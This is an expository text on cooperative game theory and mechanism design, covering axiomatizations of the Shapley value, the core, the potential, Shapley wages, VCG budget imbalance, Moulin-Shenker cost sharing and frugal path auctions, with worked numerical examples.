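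### Young's argument without additivity

The economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be justified without additivity. In the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982), and in an article published in 1985, he replaced both additivity and the null-member axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. If $v$ and $w$ are two team values for the same people, and member $i$ adds at least as much to every group under $v$ as under $w$, then $i$'s payment must be at least as high under $v$. So if $i$ adds the same amounts under both, $i$ receives the same payment under both, whatever else has changed. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and budget balance.

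Pintér's (2008) proof in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* moves from one team to another with more identical members, while keeping one person's additions the same. The workshop needs only one such step. The employer adds 0 to the empty group, 100 to either worker alone and 100 to the two workers together. Now take a team of three identical people in which one person alone earns nothing, any two earn 100 and all three earn 200. Each of them also adds 0, 100 and 100, and by symmetry and budget balance each must receive 200/3 = 66.7. The employer adds the same amounts, so must also receive 66.7. Clara and Dan are identical, so they split the remaining 33.3 equally. The argument uses neither orders nor additivity. If all three members differ, we need two intermediate teams instead of one.

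Young assumed in a working paper that two separate groups never earn less together than apart. Ana and Ben don't satisfy this assumption, since each could earn 100 alone but they earn only 100 as a pair. The published theorem does not need the assumption. Pintér also proved that the result holds if we consider only teams of substitutes, or only teams of complements. So the conclusion for a team of substitutes doesn't depend on comparing it with other kinds of teams.

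Marginal contribution also satisfies strong monotonicity and symmetry. Like the Shapley value, it pays members only for what they add to groups, but it counts only what a member adds to everyone else together. The Shapley value also counts what the member adds to every smaller group, and its weights on these additions are the only ones that satisfy both properties and make the payments add up to exactly $v(N)$ in every possible team.

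*Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) defines the "marginality principle" as the idea that a person's share should depend only on their own contribution to output. In a competitive labour market, wages equal marginal products whether or not anyone thinks this is just. The chapter applies the principle to people who cooperate instead of competing, and again arrives at the Shapley value.

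### Where the shares lie, and what they hide

A member's marginal contribution is what they add when they arrive last, and their solo earnings are what they add when they arrive first. Among substitutes, the Shapley value is at least the marginal contribution and at most the solo earnings. Among complements, the two limits are reversed. In the team whose value is 60, 90 or 100 with one, two or three identical members, each member's Shapley value is 33.3, between the marginal contribution of 10 and the solo earnings of 60.

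The workers in the workshop are substitutes for each other but complements to the employer, so the workshop fits neither description. The employer's Shapley value of 66.7 is below their marginal contribution of 100, and each worker's Shapley value of 16.7 is above their marginal contribution of 0.

A team of $n$ identical members always divides its earnings into shares of $v(N)/n$, however many of them it needs. Suppose four identical people earn 100 if enough of them are present:

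| People the job needs | Marginal contribution of each | Shapley value of each | Earnings if one person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether the team can spare anyone. The marginal contributions show this, though they don't distinguish a team with one spare member from a team with three. Symmetry and budget balance alone force each member's value to be 25, so any rule that satisfies both would leave out the same information, whether or not it averages over orderings.

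When members differ, the Shapley value responds only partly to how replaceable they are. If Clara and Dan each had a job in the workshop worth 50 that the other could not do, their marginal contributions would be 50 each and their Shapley values 25 each. If instead there is one job worth 100 that either can do, their marginal contributions fall to zero, while their Shapley values fall by a third, to 16.7 each.

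### Competition and the core

If Clara and Dan compete for the job, neither can hold out for 16.7. Suppose the employer offers each of them that amount. The employer could drop Dan, pay Clara 20 and keep 80, which leaves both the employer and Clara better off. Dan could then offer to do the job for 10, and Clara could reply with 5. As long as the person doing the job earns more than zero, the other can offer to do it for less.

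Game theorists describe the outcome with the core, the set of divisions of $v(N)$ that give every group at least what it could earn by itself. In the workshop, the employer and Clara can earn 100 without Dan, so together they must get at least 100. There is only 100 to divide, so Dan gets nothing. By the same argument, Clara gets nothing. The only division in the core is therefore 100 for the employer and 0 for each worker, which equals their marginal contributions.

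More generally, in the core nobody can receive more than their marginal contribution. Everyone except $i$ must get at least $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ between them, which leaves at most $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ for $i$. A redundant member therefore gets at most zero. For Ana and Ben the core is empty, because each would have to get at least the 100 they could earn alone.

The Shapley value does not treat such outside offers as decisive. It pays Clara for the order in which the employer comes first and she comes second, when Dan is not yet there to undercut her, whereas in the core he is always available. It matters a good deal whether the employer can take competing bids. Stovall (2021), in *Fair Compensation*, argues that the core is much less compelling inside an existing firm, because the workers already belong to the organisation, a group of them can't leave with the firm's technology,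 and nobody knows what they would produce elsewhere. For an employer still hiring in an open market, zero pay is a much better prediction, unless the workers can agree to bargain together.

The Shapley value can lie in the core. If members are complements, paying everyone what they add in any fixed order gives a division in the core. The Shapley value averages these divisions over every order, and an average of divisions in the core is also in the core. For other teams, it may lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. In an example from *The Shapley value*, three people earn nothing alone and 120 together, while the three pairs would earn 90, 80 and 70. The Shapley values are 45, 40 and 35. The first two people get 85 between them but could earn 90 by leaving together. The marginal contributions to the full team are 50, 40 and 30, which happen to add up to 120 and are the only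 division in the core.

The gap in the workshop also shrinks as more workers apply. With $m$ interchangeable workers, the employer adds 100 in every order unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is $100m/(m+1)$. With nine workers, the employer gets 90 and each worker gets about 1.1.

Something similar happens when both sides of a market grow. If there are two employers and four workers, and each workshop needs one worker, a worker's Shapley value is 13.3. With a hundred employers and two hundred workers, it is about 0.9. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, studied games with so many players that no individual makes a difference. Under assumptions that fit many economic cases, the Shapley value is the only division in the core. Hart describes a later theorem by Wooders and Zame for large but finite games. If everyone has enough close substitutes, and one person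 can add only a limited amount, no group could gain more than a small amount per head by leaving the Shapley division.

That theorem also assumes that groups never lose by joining together, so it does not cover many people who can each do the same single job without an employer. Their Shapley values add up to 100 however many there are, while their marginal contributions add up to zero.

### A marginal contribution to a different function

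Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, found that the Shapley value is itself a kind of marginal contribution. They replaced $v$ with another function, $P$, which they called the potential. It starts at zero for the empty group, and they required the differences that individual members make to it to add up to the team's actual earnings:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \big[\, P(N) - P(N \setminus \{i\}) \,\big] = v(N).$$

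The same equation has to hold for every smaller group. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, rearranges it as

$$P(N) = \frac{1}{n} \Big[\, v(N) + \sum_{i \in N} P(N \setminus \{i\}) \,\Big],$$

which lets us calculate $P$ for single members, then for pairs, and so on up to the full team. There is therefore only one possible $P$, and each member's difference turns out to be their Shapley value. The synergies give a quick way to see this. If $P$ is the sum of $d(T)/|T|$ over all groups $T$ in the team, then removing $i$ removes exactly the terms that make up $i$'s Shapley value, and we already know that those values add up to $v(N)$.

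For Ana and Ben, $P$ is 100 for each alone and (100 + 100 + 100)/2 = 150 for the pair, so each receives 150 − 100 = 50. In the workshop, $P$ is 50 for the employer with one worker, 0 for the two workers without the employer, and (100 + 50 + 50 + 0)/3 = 66.7 for all three. The employer receives 66.7 − 0 = 66.7, and each worker receives 66.7 − 50 = 16.7.

*Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2024) gives the potential a more concrete meaning, which Casajus had found ten years earlier. Members arrive in random order, and each newcomer is equally likely to join any one of the people already there or to start a new group. The potential is the expected total that all the groups earn. Ana and Ben are together half the time, earning 100 between them, and apart the other half, earning 100 each, so the average is 150. Without Ben, Ana earns 100.

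This explains how a redundant member can make a difference of 50. But a critic could object that the calculation has Ana and Ben earning 200 by working apart half of the time, while the actual team never earns 200 and would still lose nothing if Ben left. The potential shows that the Shapley value has the same form as marginal contribution, but not that Ben is worth 50 to this team.

The potential does answer a different worry, that the axioms rely on comparisons with unrelated teams, because it uses only the team and the smaller groups within it. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need little more than this. They determine a team's payments even when applied only to the games we can build by adding and subtracting that team's own subgames.

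The potential also implies that any two members have equal effects on each other's payments, a condition that Myerson used in 1980 to characterise the Shapley value. If Dan leaves the workshop, the employer and Clara split the 100 equally, so the employer's payment falls by 16.7, from 66.7 to 50. If the employer leaves, Dan's payment also falls by 16.7, from 16.7 to 0. Clara and Dan affect each other equally too, but each would gain 33.3 if the other left.

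The other property is consistency, which means paying some members off does not change what the rest should get. Suppose Dan takes his Shapley payment and leaves the negotiation but stays available for work. In the full team he receives 16.7, so the employer and Clara have 83.3 left to divide. If the employer refused to work with Clara, the employer and Dan would earn 100 and Dan's Shapley value would be 50, leaving the employer with 50. Without the employer, Clara and Dan would earn nothing. The employer and Clara can therefore gain 83.3 − 50 = 33.3 by agreeing. If they split that gain equally, the employer gets 66.7 and Clara gets 16.7, as before. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) restates Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that is consistent in this sense and splits the gain equally between two people.

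### Shapley wages

The Shapley value also appears in economic models of pay, partly as a prediction of how bargaining will turn out. Stole and Zwiebel proposed the best-known model in 1996. A firm bargains with each employee separately, no contract is binding, and if someone leaves, the firm bargains again with those who remain. Suppose each negotiation splits the gains from agreement equally. With only Clara employed, she and the employer get 50 each. With both workers employed at a wage $w$, the employer keeps $100 - 2w$, and would keep 50 if either of them left. Equal gains mean that

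$$(100 - 2w) - 50 = w,$$

so $w$ is 16.7 and the employer keeps 66.7, which are the Shapley values.

In this model, the employer has a reason to keep Dan even though Clara can do all the work. Dan costs 16.7, but his presence lowers Clara's wage from 50 to 16.7. The two workers can't undercut each other to zero, as they can in the core, because a worker who leaves can't come back and the other can then demand half.

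*Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2016) cites this result as one reason labour economists use the Shapley value. The result depends quite heavily on the bargaining procedure, however. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio later found that the exact sequence of offers in the 1996 paper favours workers who bargain early, and designed a different procedure that does lead to the Shapley value.

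Other researchers ask which wage rules are fair. Stovall considers a firm that gives each worker one task to maximise total output, such as a car dealership that assigns salespeople to shifts. He compares the Shapley value with equal pay and with paying workers what they each produce. Suppose one salesperson would sell 101 in the evening or 20 in the morning, and another would sell 100 in the evening or 20 in the morning. The dealership puts the first on evenings and the second on mornings, for a total of 121. If it pays them what they sell, they get 101 and 20, although they are almost equally good. Their marginal contributions are 21 and 20, and their Shapley values are 61 and 60.

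Suppose the first salesperson improves and could sell 30 in the morning. The best plan is then to swap the shifts, which brings total sales to 130. If each person is paid for their own sales, the improvement cuts the first salesperson's pay from 101 to 30. Under the Shapley value, their pay rises from 61 to 65.5, and Young's condition guarantees that it never falls in such a case. Stovall proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that pays out all the output and gives any two workers equal effects on each other's pay. But he finds that it violates a mild form of additivity in this setting.

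Aguiar and colleagues allow people to work different numbers of hours, so two workers with the same abilities can receive different Shapley wages if one works longer. They also measure how far an actual pay scheme is from the Shapley wages and divide that distance into parts for departures from budget balance, from equal pay for identical workers, and from paying people only for what they add. This calculation needs data on just one set of hours and wages, plus knowledge of what the firm would have produced without some of its workers.

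Aguiar and colleagues examine piece work, among other schemes. It pays a fixed rate for each unit of labour, so nobody's wage depends on how much other people work. In general, it violates all the Shapley axioms. They also find the piece rates that come closest to the Shapley wages, and these rates satisfy every axiom except budget balance.

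## Whether the payments add up to what the team earns

The Shapley value always pays out exactly what the team earns, but VCG usually doesn't. Suppose three identical members earn 100 together. If they are substitutes, so that one alone would earn 60 and two would earn 90, VCG pays out 30 in total and leaves 70 over. If they are complements, so that one alone would earn 10 and two would earn 40, VCG pays out 180, and someone has to supply the extra 80.

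The members can't simply share whatever is left over. When either Ana or Ben can do the job, at costs of 30 and 50, VCG pays Ana 50 and another 50 remains. If they split the remainder equally, Ben receives 25 for doing nothing. But Ben's report sets Ana's payment, so he could report 32 instead. Ana would still get the job, her payment would fall to 32, and Ben's half of the remainder would rise to 34. To keep honesty best for both of them, the remainder has to go to someone whose own report plays no part, such as an owner. (There are safer ways to return some of it to the members.)

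In a firm with an owner, this money is profit, but in a partnership it is money the members have earned and can't take out. A deficit is usually harder to accept. When the job needed both Ana and Ben, the VCG payments came to 140 for work worth 100, and few employers would agree to that. A public authority might, if it cared about total surplus and had a budget to cover the gap.

### Why no truthful rule can always balance

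Economists showed in the 1970s that no choice of the subtracted term $h_i$ makes the payments add up in every case. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) credits the result to Roberts and to *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free Rider Problem* (Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, 1976). Even for very simple problems, no rule is truthful, efficient and budget-balanced in every case.

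Ana and Ben's job is enough to show why. Let $a$ and $b$ be their costs, which can be any numbers from 0 to 100, and let $W(a,b)$ be the surplus when the cheaper of them does the job. Holmström's theorem says that any truthful and efficient rule must give each of them a net gain of $W$ minus a term that depends only on the other's report. If the payments add up to what the job earns, the two net gains add up to $W$:

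$$\big[W(a,b) - h_A(b)\big] + \big[W(a,b) - h_B(a)\big] = W(a,b).$$

This simplifies to

$$W(a,b) = h_A(b) + h_B(a).$$

The surplus would have to be the sum of one part that depends only on Ben's cost and another that depends only on Ana's. A rise in Ana's cost from 30 to 50 would then change the surplus by the same amount whatever Ben's cost was. But the surplus stays at 70 if Ben's cost is 30, because he can do the job instead, and falls from 70 to 50 if his cost is 50. No choice of $h_A$ and $h_B$ can produce both results.

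Forcing some members to accept a loss doesn't solve the organiser's problem, because the argument holds even if people can't refuse to take part. But it holds only when the members' costs interact. Suppose the job takes both Ana and Ben, and everyone knows that neither has a cost above 50. The organiser can pay them 50 each, which is truthful, efficient and balanced, because the job should always go ahead and the organiser doesn't need to know their exact costs. This no longer works if costs can be higher. If Ana's cost is 60 and Ben's is 10, the job is worth doing, but Ana would refuse to do it for 50.

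### Hidden effort is a different problem

Holmstrom proved a theorem in 1982 that sounds similar. In his model, the organiser knows what work costs each member but can't see how much of it they do, so pay can depend only on the team's total output.

Suppose a team has two members, and each hour either of them works adds 20 to output. A member's first hour costs them 1, the next 3, then 5, and so on. Each should work ten hours, since the tenth costs 19 and an eleventh would cost 21. But if they share output equally, each gets only 10 from an hour of their own work, so each stops after five hours.

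No other way of dividing the whole output gets the members to work efficiently. Suppose all $n$ members are making the efficient effort, and one of them slacks off just enough to lower output by a small amount $\delta$. At the efficient level, this saves that member about $\delta$ in effort, so their pay must fall by at least about $\delta$ to deter them. The organiser can't tell who slacked off, so the same drop in output must lower every member's pay by at least about $\delta$, or about $n\delta$ in total. But if their pay always adds up to the output, it falls by only $\delta$ in total. This argument works even if pay jumps at some level of output, whereas the simpler calculus proof covers only smooth sharing rules.

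An outsider who can keep money solves the problem. The two members produce 400 if each works ten hours, which costs each of them 100. The outsider promises each member 200 if output reaches 400 and nothing otherwise. As long as one works ten hours, the other does best to work ten hours too, and gains 100. The payments then add up to the whole output. If output is only 380, the outsider keeps all of it. This threat would not work if the members could share the 380 between themselves afterwards.

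So in Holmstrom's model, the outsider need not keep anything when everyone behaves as intended. When costs are private, the payments can fail to balance even if everyone is honest, as with the 50 left over when Ana does the job. The two problems also require different information. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a profit-sharing rule that always balances and still leads to efficient effort, because pay can depend on some statistic of the members' efforts as well as on output. Better records of effort would not help with Ana and Ben's job, because everyone can already see who did the work, but only the worker knows what it cost them.

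### Two ways to share the cost of a network

An organiser who wants honest reports therefore has to give up either budget balance or efficiency. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) compares VCG, which gives up budget balance, with a mechanism built on the Shapley value, which gives up efficiency. The published version is *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 2001).

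In their model, a group of users may get access to a network. Serving the users in $S$ costs $C(S)$, which everyone knows, but only user $i$ knows $u_i$, the most they would pay for access. The cost function is submodular, so each extra user adds less to the cost when more people already have access. The surplus that a group $S$ can produce by itself is

$$w(S) = \max_{T \subseteq S} \Big[ \sum_{i \in T} u_i - C(T) \Big],$$

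where $T$ is the set of people in the group who actually get access.

The costs are submodular, but the surplus is supermodular, because a newcomer is cheaper to serve when others are already connected and therefore adds more surplus. Suppose access costs 6 for one user and 8 for two, and each of two users values it at 5. One user alone produces no surplus, because it would cost 6 to provide something worth 5. Together they produce 10 − 8 = 2. Each user adds 0 alone and 2 when joining the other, so they are complements. Their marginal contributions to the pair add up to 4, but there is only 2 to share.

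Moulin and Shenker's marginal contribution mechanism is VCG for this problem. It serves the efficient set of users, taking the largest if there is a tie, and charges each of them

$$x_i = u_i - \big[\, w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\}) \,\big].$$

Each of the two users pays 5 − (2 − 0) = 3, so together they pay 6 towards a cost of 8, leaving the network 2 short. Moulin and Shenker prove that any other truthful and efficient mechanism gives every user the same net gain as this one, provided it never pays people to join and never leaves an honest user worse off. Under these conditions, someone who values access at zero must pay nothing, which fixes the term $h_i$.

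The Shapley mechanism first offers everyone access at a price equal to their Shapley share of the total cost. Anyone whose reported value is below their price drops out. The mechanism then recalculates the shares for those who remain, and repeats this until nobody else drops out. In the example, each user's share is 4, both accept, and the payments cover the cost exactly.

Users do best by being honest here because prices never fall. Costs are submodular, so when someone drops out, the remaining users' shares rise or stay the same. A user who stays in at a price above their true value won't be offered a lower one later, and a user who leaves at an acceptable price gives up a possible gain.

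The mechanism uses the Shapley value to divide the cost, not the surplus, among the people it serves. If the two users value access at 5 and 9, each pays 4, so they gain 1 and 5. Dividing the surplus by Shapley value would instead give them 1.5 and 4.5. To do that, the organiser would have to base each user's price on the value that user reports, which would give users a reason to understate it.

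The Shapley mechanism sometimes fails to serve people it should. This table compares the two mechanisms for three pairs of values:

| Values of the two users | VCG charges | VCG deficit | Shapley charges | Surplus lost under Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 7 and 7 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 3.9 and 5.9 | 2.1 and 4.1 | 1.8 | nobody gets access | 1.8 |

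In the bottom row, one user refuses to pay 4. The other would then have to pay 6 alone and refuses too, although together they value access at 9.8 and serving both would cost 8.

### The worst deficit and the worst loss

Moulin and Shenker worked out how bad each problem can get when the organiser knows the costs but nothing about the users' values. With $n$ users, the largest possible VCG deficit is

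$$\sum_{i \in N} C(N \setminus \{i\}) - (n-1)\,C(N),$$

and the largest possible loss of surplus under the Shapley mechanism is

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subseteq N} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\, C(S) \;-\; C(N).$$

For the two users, the worst deficit is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4, as in the middle row of the table. The worst loss is 3 + 3 + 4 − 8 = 2, and the actual loss approaches 2 as the values approach 4 and 6 from below.

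Other ways of dividing the cost also give truthful, balanced mechanisms, as long as nobody's share goes up when another user joins. Moulin and Shenker's main theorem is that, of all these mechanisms, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the first user pays $s$ and the second pays $8 - s$ when both have access, and a user served alone pays 6. If the first user's value is just below $s$ and the second's is just below 6, neither gets access, and the loss is close to $s + 6 - 8 = s - 2$. If their values are just below 6 and $8 - s$ instead, the loss is close to $6 - s$. These two losses always average 2, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal, at $s = 4$.

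The general proof follows the same lines. Each order of the users gives a set of values that the mechanism handles badly. However the cost is divided, the average of the resulting losses over all orders is Hart and Mas-Colell's potential for the cost function, minus $C(N)$. Because this average is fixed, the worst loss is smallest when all the losses are equal, and only the Shapley shares make them equal. Unlike in arguments for the Shapley value based on axioms, equal payments for identical users follow from keeping the worst loss small, rather than being assumed.

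With two users, the worst loss is always half the worst deficit, and with three it is never larger than the worst deficit. In bigger groups, either can be larger. Suppose a service costs 100 however many people use it:

| Number of users | Worst VCG deficit | Worst loss under Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 83 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 |
| 10 | 100 | 193 |

The VCG deficit can be the whole cost. Dobzinski and Ovadia point out in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* that if everyone values the service at more than its cost of 100, VCG raises nothing, because no single user adds to the cost. The Shapley mechanism recovers the full cost from those users. With four people, its worst case is when their values are just below 25, 33.3, 50 and 100. The price starts at 25 each, and one person declines. It rises to 33.3 for the other three, another declines, and so on until nobody is left, although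 together the four valued the service at about 208.

The comparison reverses if three of four users cost 100 each and the fourth is free. The worst deficit is then 300 and the worst loss is 75. In general, the worst deficit can be up to $n$ times the worst loss, while the worst loss can be at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times the worst deficit, a factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of $n$. Moulin and Shenker also studied tree-shaped networks. When users sit along a single line and every link costs the same, the worst loss overtakes the worst deficit at six users and keeps growing relative to it. On a tree that splits in two at every branch, the worst loss levels off at about 12% above the worst deficit.

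The deficits and surplus losses in these comparisons aren't equivalent, because a deficit moves money from the people who cover it to the users, whereas lost surplus benefits nobody. If a public authority can raise money cheaply, a deficit of 100 may matter much less than a surplus loss of 50. If nobody will cover a deficit, VCG can't be used. Moulin and Shenker preferred the balanced mechanisms, mainly because these resist collusion and give the organiser more choice about who pays what.

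The worst cases may also be untypical. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that the Shapley mechanism never loses more than $\tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ times the cost of the efficient plan, where $k$ is the number of people that the plan serves. No truthful mechanism that always covers its costs can guarantee any fixed fraction of the possible surplus, because there are always cases where the surplus is positive but tiny compared with the cost, and the mechanism serves nobody. When the surplus is large, the same bound is reassuring. If the efficient plan serves four people and its surplus is five times its cost, the Shapley mechanism keeps at least 78% of that surplus. Looking for a better mechanism outside Moulin and Shenker's class would not help much in the worst case. Dobzinski and Ovadia cite a proof that, for any truthful mechanism that covers its costs, the guarantee must get worse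 at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of users. (The proof measures performance by the cost of the service plus the value lost by those who go without it.)

VCG can also give the person who covers the deficit a reason to reject better technology. Suppose both users value access at 7, and a new method cuts the cost of serving both from 8 to 6, while serving one still costs 6. Total surplus rises by 2, but each user's VCG charge falls from 2 to 0, so the deficit grows from 4 to 6. Under the Shapley mechanism, each user's price falls from 4 to 3, and the payments still exactly cover the cost.

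VCG can be much easier to run than the Shapley mechanism. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker (2001), in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, considered a film that a network sends to many receivers along a tree of links. Under the Shapley mechanism, everyone downstream of a link splits its cost equally, but the computers in the network have to work out who will accept which price. VCG needs only two messages over each link. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved, in a somewhat restricted model of computation, that the total number of messages for the Shapley mechanism can grow with the square of the size of the network.

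The case for the Shapley mechanism depends heavily on submodular costs. Suppose access costs 2 for one user but 8 for two, perhaps because of congestion, and both users value it at 3. The mechanism offers each user access for 4, and both decline if they are honest. If one claims a value of 5, the other drops out, the price falls to 2, and the liar gains 1. Moulin and Shenker note that when costs are supermodular, the mechanisms that remain truthful and balanced essentially add users in a fixed order and charge each one the resulting increase in cost, so identical users pay different amounts. VCG stays truthful and efficient, but it may run a surplus or a deficit.

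### How much VCG can overpay complements

The network users were buying a service, but when an organiser hires complements instead, the deficit can be far larger than the value of the work. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (Chen, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives an extreme example. A customer can send data between two points by either of two routes. One is a single link that costs its owner 1. The other is a chain of $n$ links, each with a different owner and a cost of zero. VCG chooses the chain because its total cost is lower. If any one of its links were missing, the customer would have to use the single link at a cost of 1, so VCG pays each owner in the chain 1. The customer therefore pays $n$ in total, although the single link costs only 1.

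If the customer knew the costs and used the Shapley value to divide the saving of 1 among the $n$ owners, each would get $1/n$. But the customer would have to learn the costs in some way other than asking the owners, who would have the same reason to exaggerate as Ana did when she expected half the surplus.

The customer can overpay even when every link has a cost and the rival route is only slightly more expensive. Suppose a route has ten links that cost 10 each, and the only alternative costs 110. Any one owner could ask for up to 20 before the customer switched, so VCG pays each of them 20. The total is 200, because the rival route limits each owner's payment but not the sum. Archer and Tardos (2002), in *Frugal path mechanisms*, pointed out that payments can grow in proportion to the number of links even when the rival route is almost as cheap. *First-Price Path Auctions* attributes this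 to the bonus that the customer has to pay every owner on the route.

Archer and Tardos asked whether a different truthful rule could avoid this. They looked at rules that give each route a score, which rises with its bids, and choose the route with the lowest score. VCG's score is the sum of the bids, but a rule could also penalise routes with many links. The customer can pay just as large a premium under any of these rules.

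In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz then proved a slightly weaker bound for every truthful rule that pays losers nothing and never pays winners less than their cost. Suppose there are two separate routes, each with ten links that bid 10. Each route has ten versions in which exactly one link bids 20 instead. There are 100 ways to pair a version of one route with a version of the other, and one route must lose each time. Since there are only 20 versions, at least one must lose five or more times. Call its route red and the other blue.

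With that version of the red route, which costs 110, the blue route still wins if all its links bid 10, because under a truthful rule a winner can't lose by lowering its bid. At least five of the blue links could each have bid 20 and won. A truthful rule must pay a winner the highest bid that would have won, so these five get at least 20 each, and the other five get at least 10 each. The customer pays at least 150 for a route that costs 100, when the alternative costs 110. VCG would pay 200, which is 100 more than the route costs, and another truthful rule could save at most half of that extra 100 in this case.

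A customer who knows how costs are distributed can pay less on average than under VCG. Elkind and colleagues found the rule with the lowest expected payment and compared it with VCG for several natural distributions of costs. With $n$ links, the customer paid about $\sqrt{n}$ times the true cost of the route under VCG, but at most a logarithmic factor more than that cost under the best rule.

### When VCG doesn't overpay

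We need a fair price to measure how much a rule overpays. *Beyond VCG*, by Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, uses roughly the least that the customer would pay if everyone received their own bid and no winner could gain by asking for more. On the route with ten links, the owners could raise their bids until the total reached 110, the cost of the alternative, so the fair price is 110. VCG pays 200. A rule's frugality ratio is the largest possible ratio of its payments to the fair price. For the free links in Chen and colleagues' example, VCG pays $n$ times the fair price.

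Karlin and colleagues proved which kinds of team give VCG a ratio of exactly 1. For any two teams that could do the job, it must be possible to pair the people who are only in the first with those who are only in the second, so that the job could still be done if any one person in the first team were replaced by their partner. Mathematicians call this structure a matroid. One example is the job that needed any two of three workers, with costs of 10, 20 and 35. The two cheaper workers could have got VCG's total of 70 by bargaining, since each could ask for up to 35 before the customer turned to the third worker.

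Links can also form a matroid. Suppose $n$ towns lie on a ring, with a possible link between each pair of neighbours, and the customer wants to connect them all. Any $n-1$ of the links will do this. If one link costs 1 and the rest are free, VCG pays 1 to each of the $n-1$ free links, as it does on the free route. But here the fair price is also $n-1$, because the costly link can replace any one of the others but not all of them at once, so each owner could hold out for 1. On the free route, the rival link replaces the whole chain, so the owners could get only 1 between them.

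Karlin and colleagues proposed a truthful rule for buying routes that gives some preference to those with fewer links. With two separate routes, it multiplies each route's total bid by the square root of its number of links and chooses the route with the lower result. Suppose a route of 100 free links competes with a single link that costs 1. The free route wins as long as ten times its total bid is no more than 1. If the other owners bid zero, each owner could bid up to 0.1 and still win, so each receives 0.1. The customer pays 10 in total, compared with 100 under VCG.

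This rule saves the customer money but can choose the more expensive route. If the 100 links cost 0.2 altogether, their score is 2 and the single link's is 1, so the rule chooses the single link, even though it costs 0.8 more. The customer still pays only 2, whereas VCG would choose the cheaper route and pay about 80. This is often a good trade for customers who care mainly about their own spending, but an organiser who wanted to keep total costs down would prefer VCG.

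When the two routes have $s_1$ and $s_2$ links, the square-root rule has a frugality ratio of $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$, and VCG's ratio is the larger of $s_1$ and $s_2$. The two rules are the same when the routes have equal numbers of links. Karlin and colleagues proved that no truthful rule could beat the square-root rule by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ for two routes, and conjectured that none could beat it at all. Chen and colleagues later proved this for all truthful rules that meet a weak technical condition. They also designed a more general rule, which weights each bid according to how the possible teams overlap, and showed that it is the best possible when the customer needs several separate routes. In *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers Flows and Cuts*, Kempe, Salek and Moore (2010) looked for cheaper truthful rules for other kinds of team, including some in which leaving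 out one person makes others indispensable.

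## Rules that lie between VCG and the Shapley value

In Ana and Ben's team, marginal contributions pay out nothing and leave 100 over. One obvious repair is to pay everyone their marginal contribution and divide the remainder equally. If $m_i$ is member $i$'s marginal contribution, each member then receives

$$m_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\, v(N) - \sum_{j \in N} m_j \,\Big].$$

Game theorists call this the equal non-separable contribution rule. It always pays out exactly $v(N)$, and for a team of ten it uses only the eleven numbers needed to calculate marginal contributions. Ana and Ben get 0 + 100/2 = 50 each. In any team of two, the rule gives the Shapley value.

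The rule still gives nothing to Clara and Dan, the two workers in the workshop, whereas their Shapley values are 16.7 each. The employer's marginal contribution is 100 and theirs are 0, so the three contributions already add up to the full 100 and there is no remainder to divide.

The rule also ignores who helped produce the remainder. Suppose Carl, who can't do the job, joins Ana and Ben. All three have marginal contributions of 0, so each receives 33.3. If the job instead needs both Ana and Ben, the marginal contributions add up to 200, and each member has to give back 33.3. Carl then pays 33.3 even though he doesn't affect the team's earnings.

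Funaki and colleagues connect this rule to VCG for a group that chooses among several options and can compensate its members with money. If we add the same constant to every VCG payment so that the payments sum to zero, the members end up with exactly their equal non-separable contributions. In this setting, marginal contributions never add up to more than the total, so nobody has to give anything back. But the constant depends on everyone's reports, so members can now gain by misreporting, as Ben did when he reported 32 instead of 50.

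### Bargaining that leads to the Shapley value

Funaki and colleagues also describe a bargaining procedure that produces Shapley payoffs. Two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, have inherited a firm and can sell it, merge it or keep it. Suppose these options are worth 60, 20 and 10 to Sophia and 30, 50 and 10 to Victoria. Selling has the highest combined value, 90.

1. Sophia sets a price for each option, which Victoria will pay her if that option goes ahead. The prices must add up to zero, so some can be negative.
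2. Victoria accepts or rejects the whole list of prices.
3. Victoria chooses an option. If she accepted the prices, she pays the price of that option, and otherwise no money changes hands.

Victoria can get 50 by rejecting the prices and choosing the merger, so Sophia has to offer her at least that. Sophia can set a price of −20 for selling and 10 for each of the other options. Victoria then gets 30 + 20 = 50 from selling and only 40 from paying for the merger. She accepts and sells, and Sophia keeps 40. If Victoria sets the prices instead, Sophia gets 60 and Victoria gets 30. When a coin toss decides who sets them, Sophia can expect 50 and Victoria 40, which are their Shapley values.

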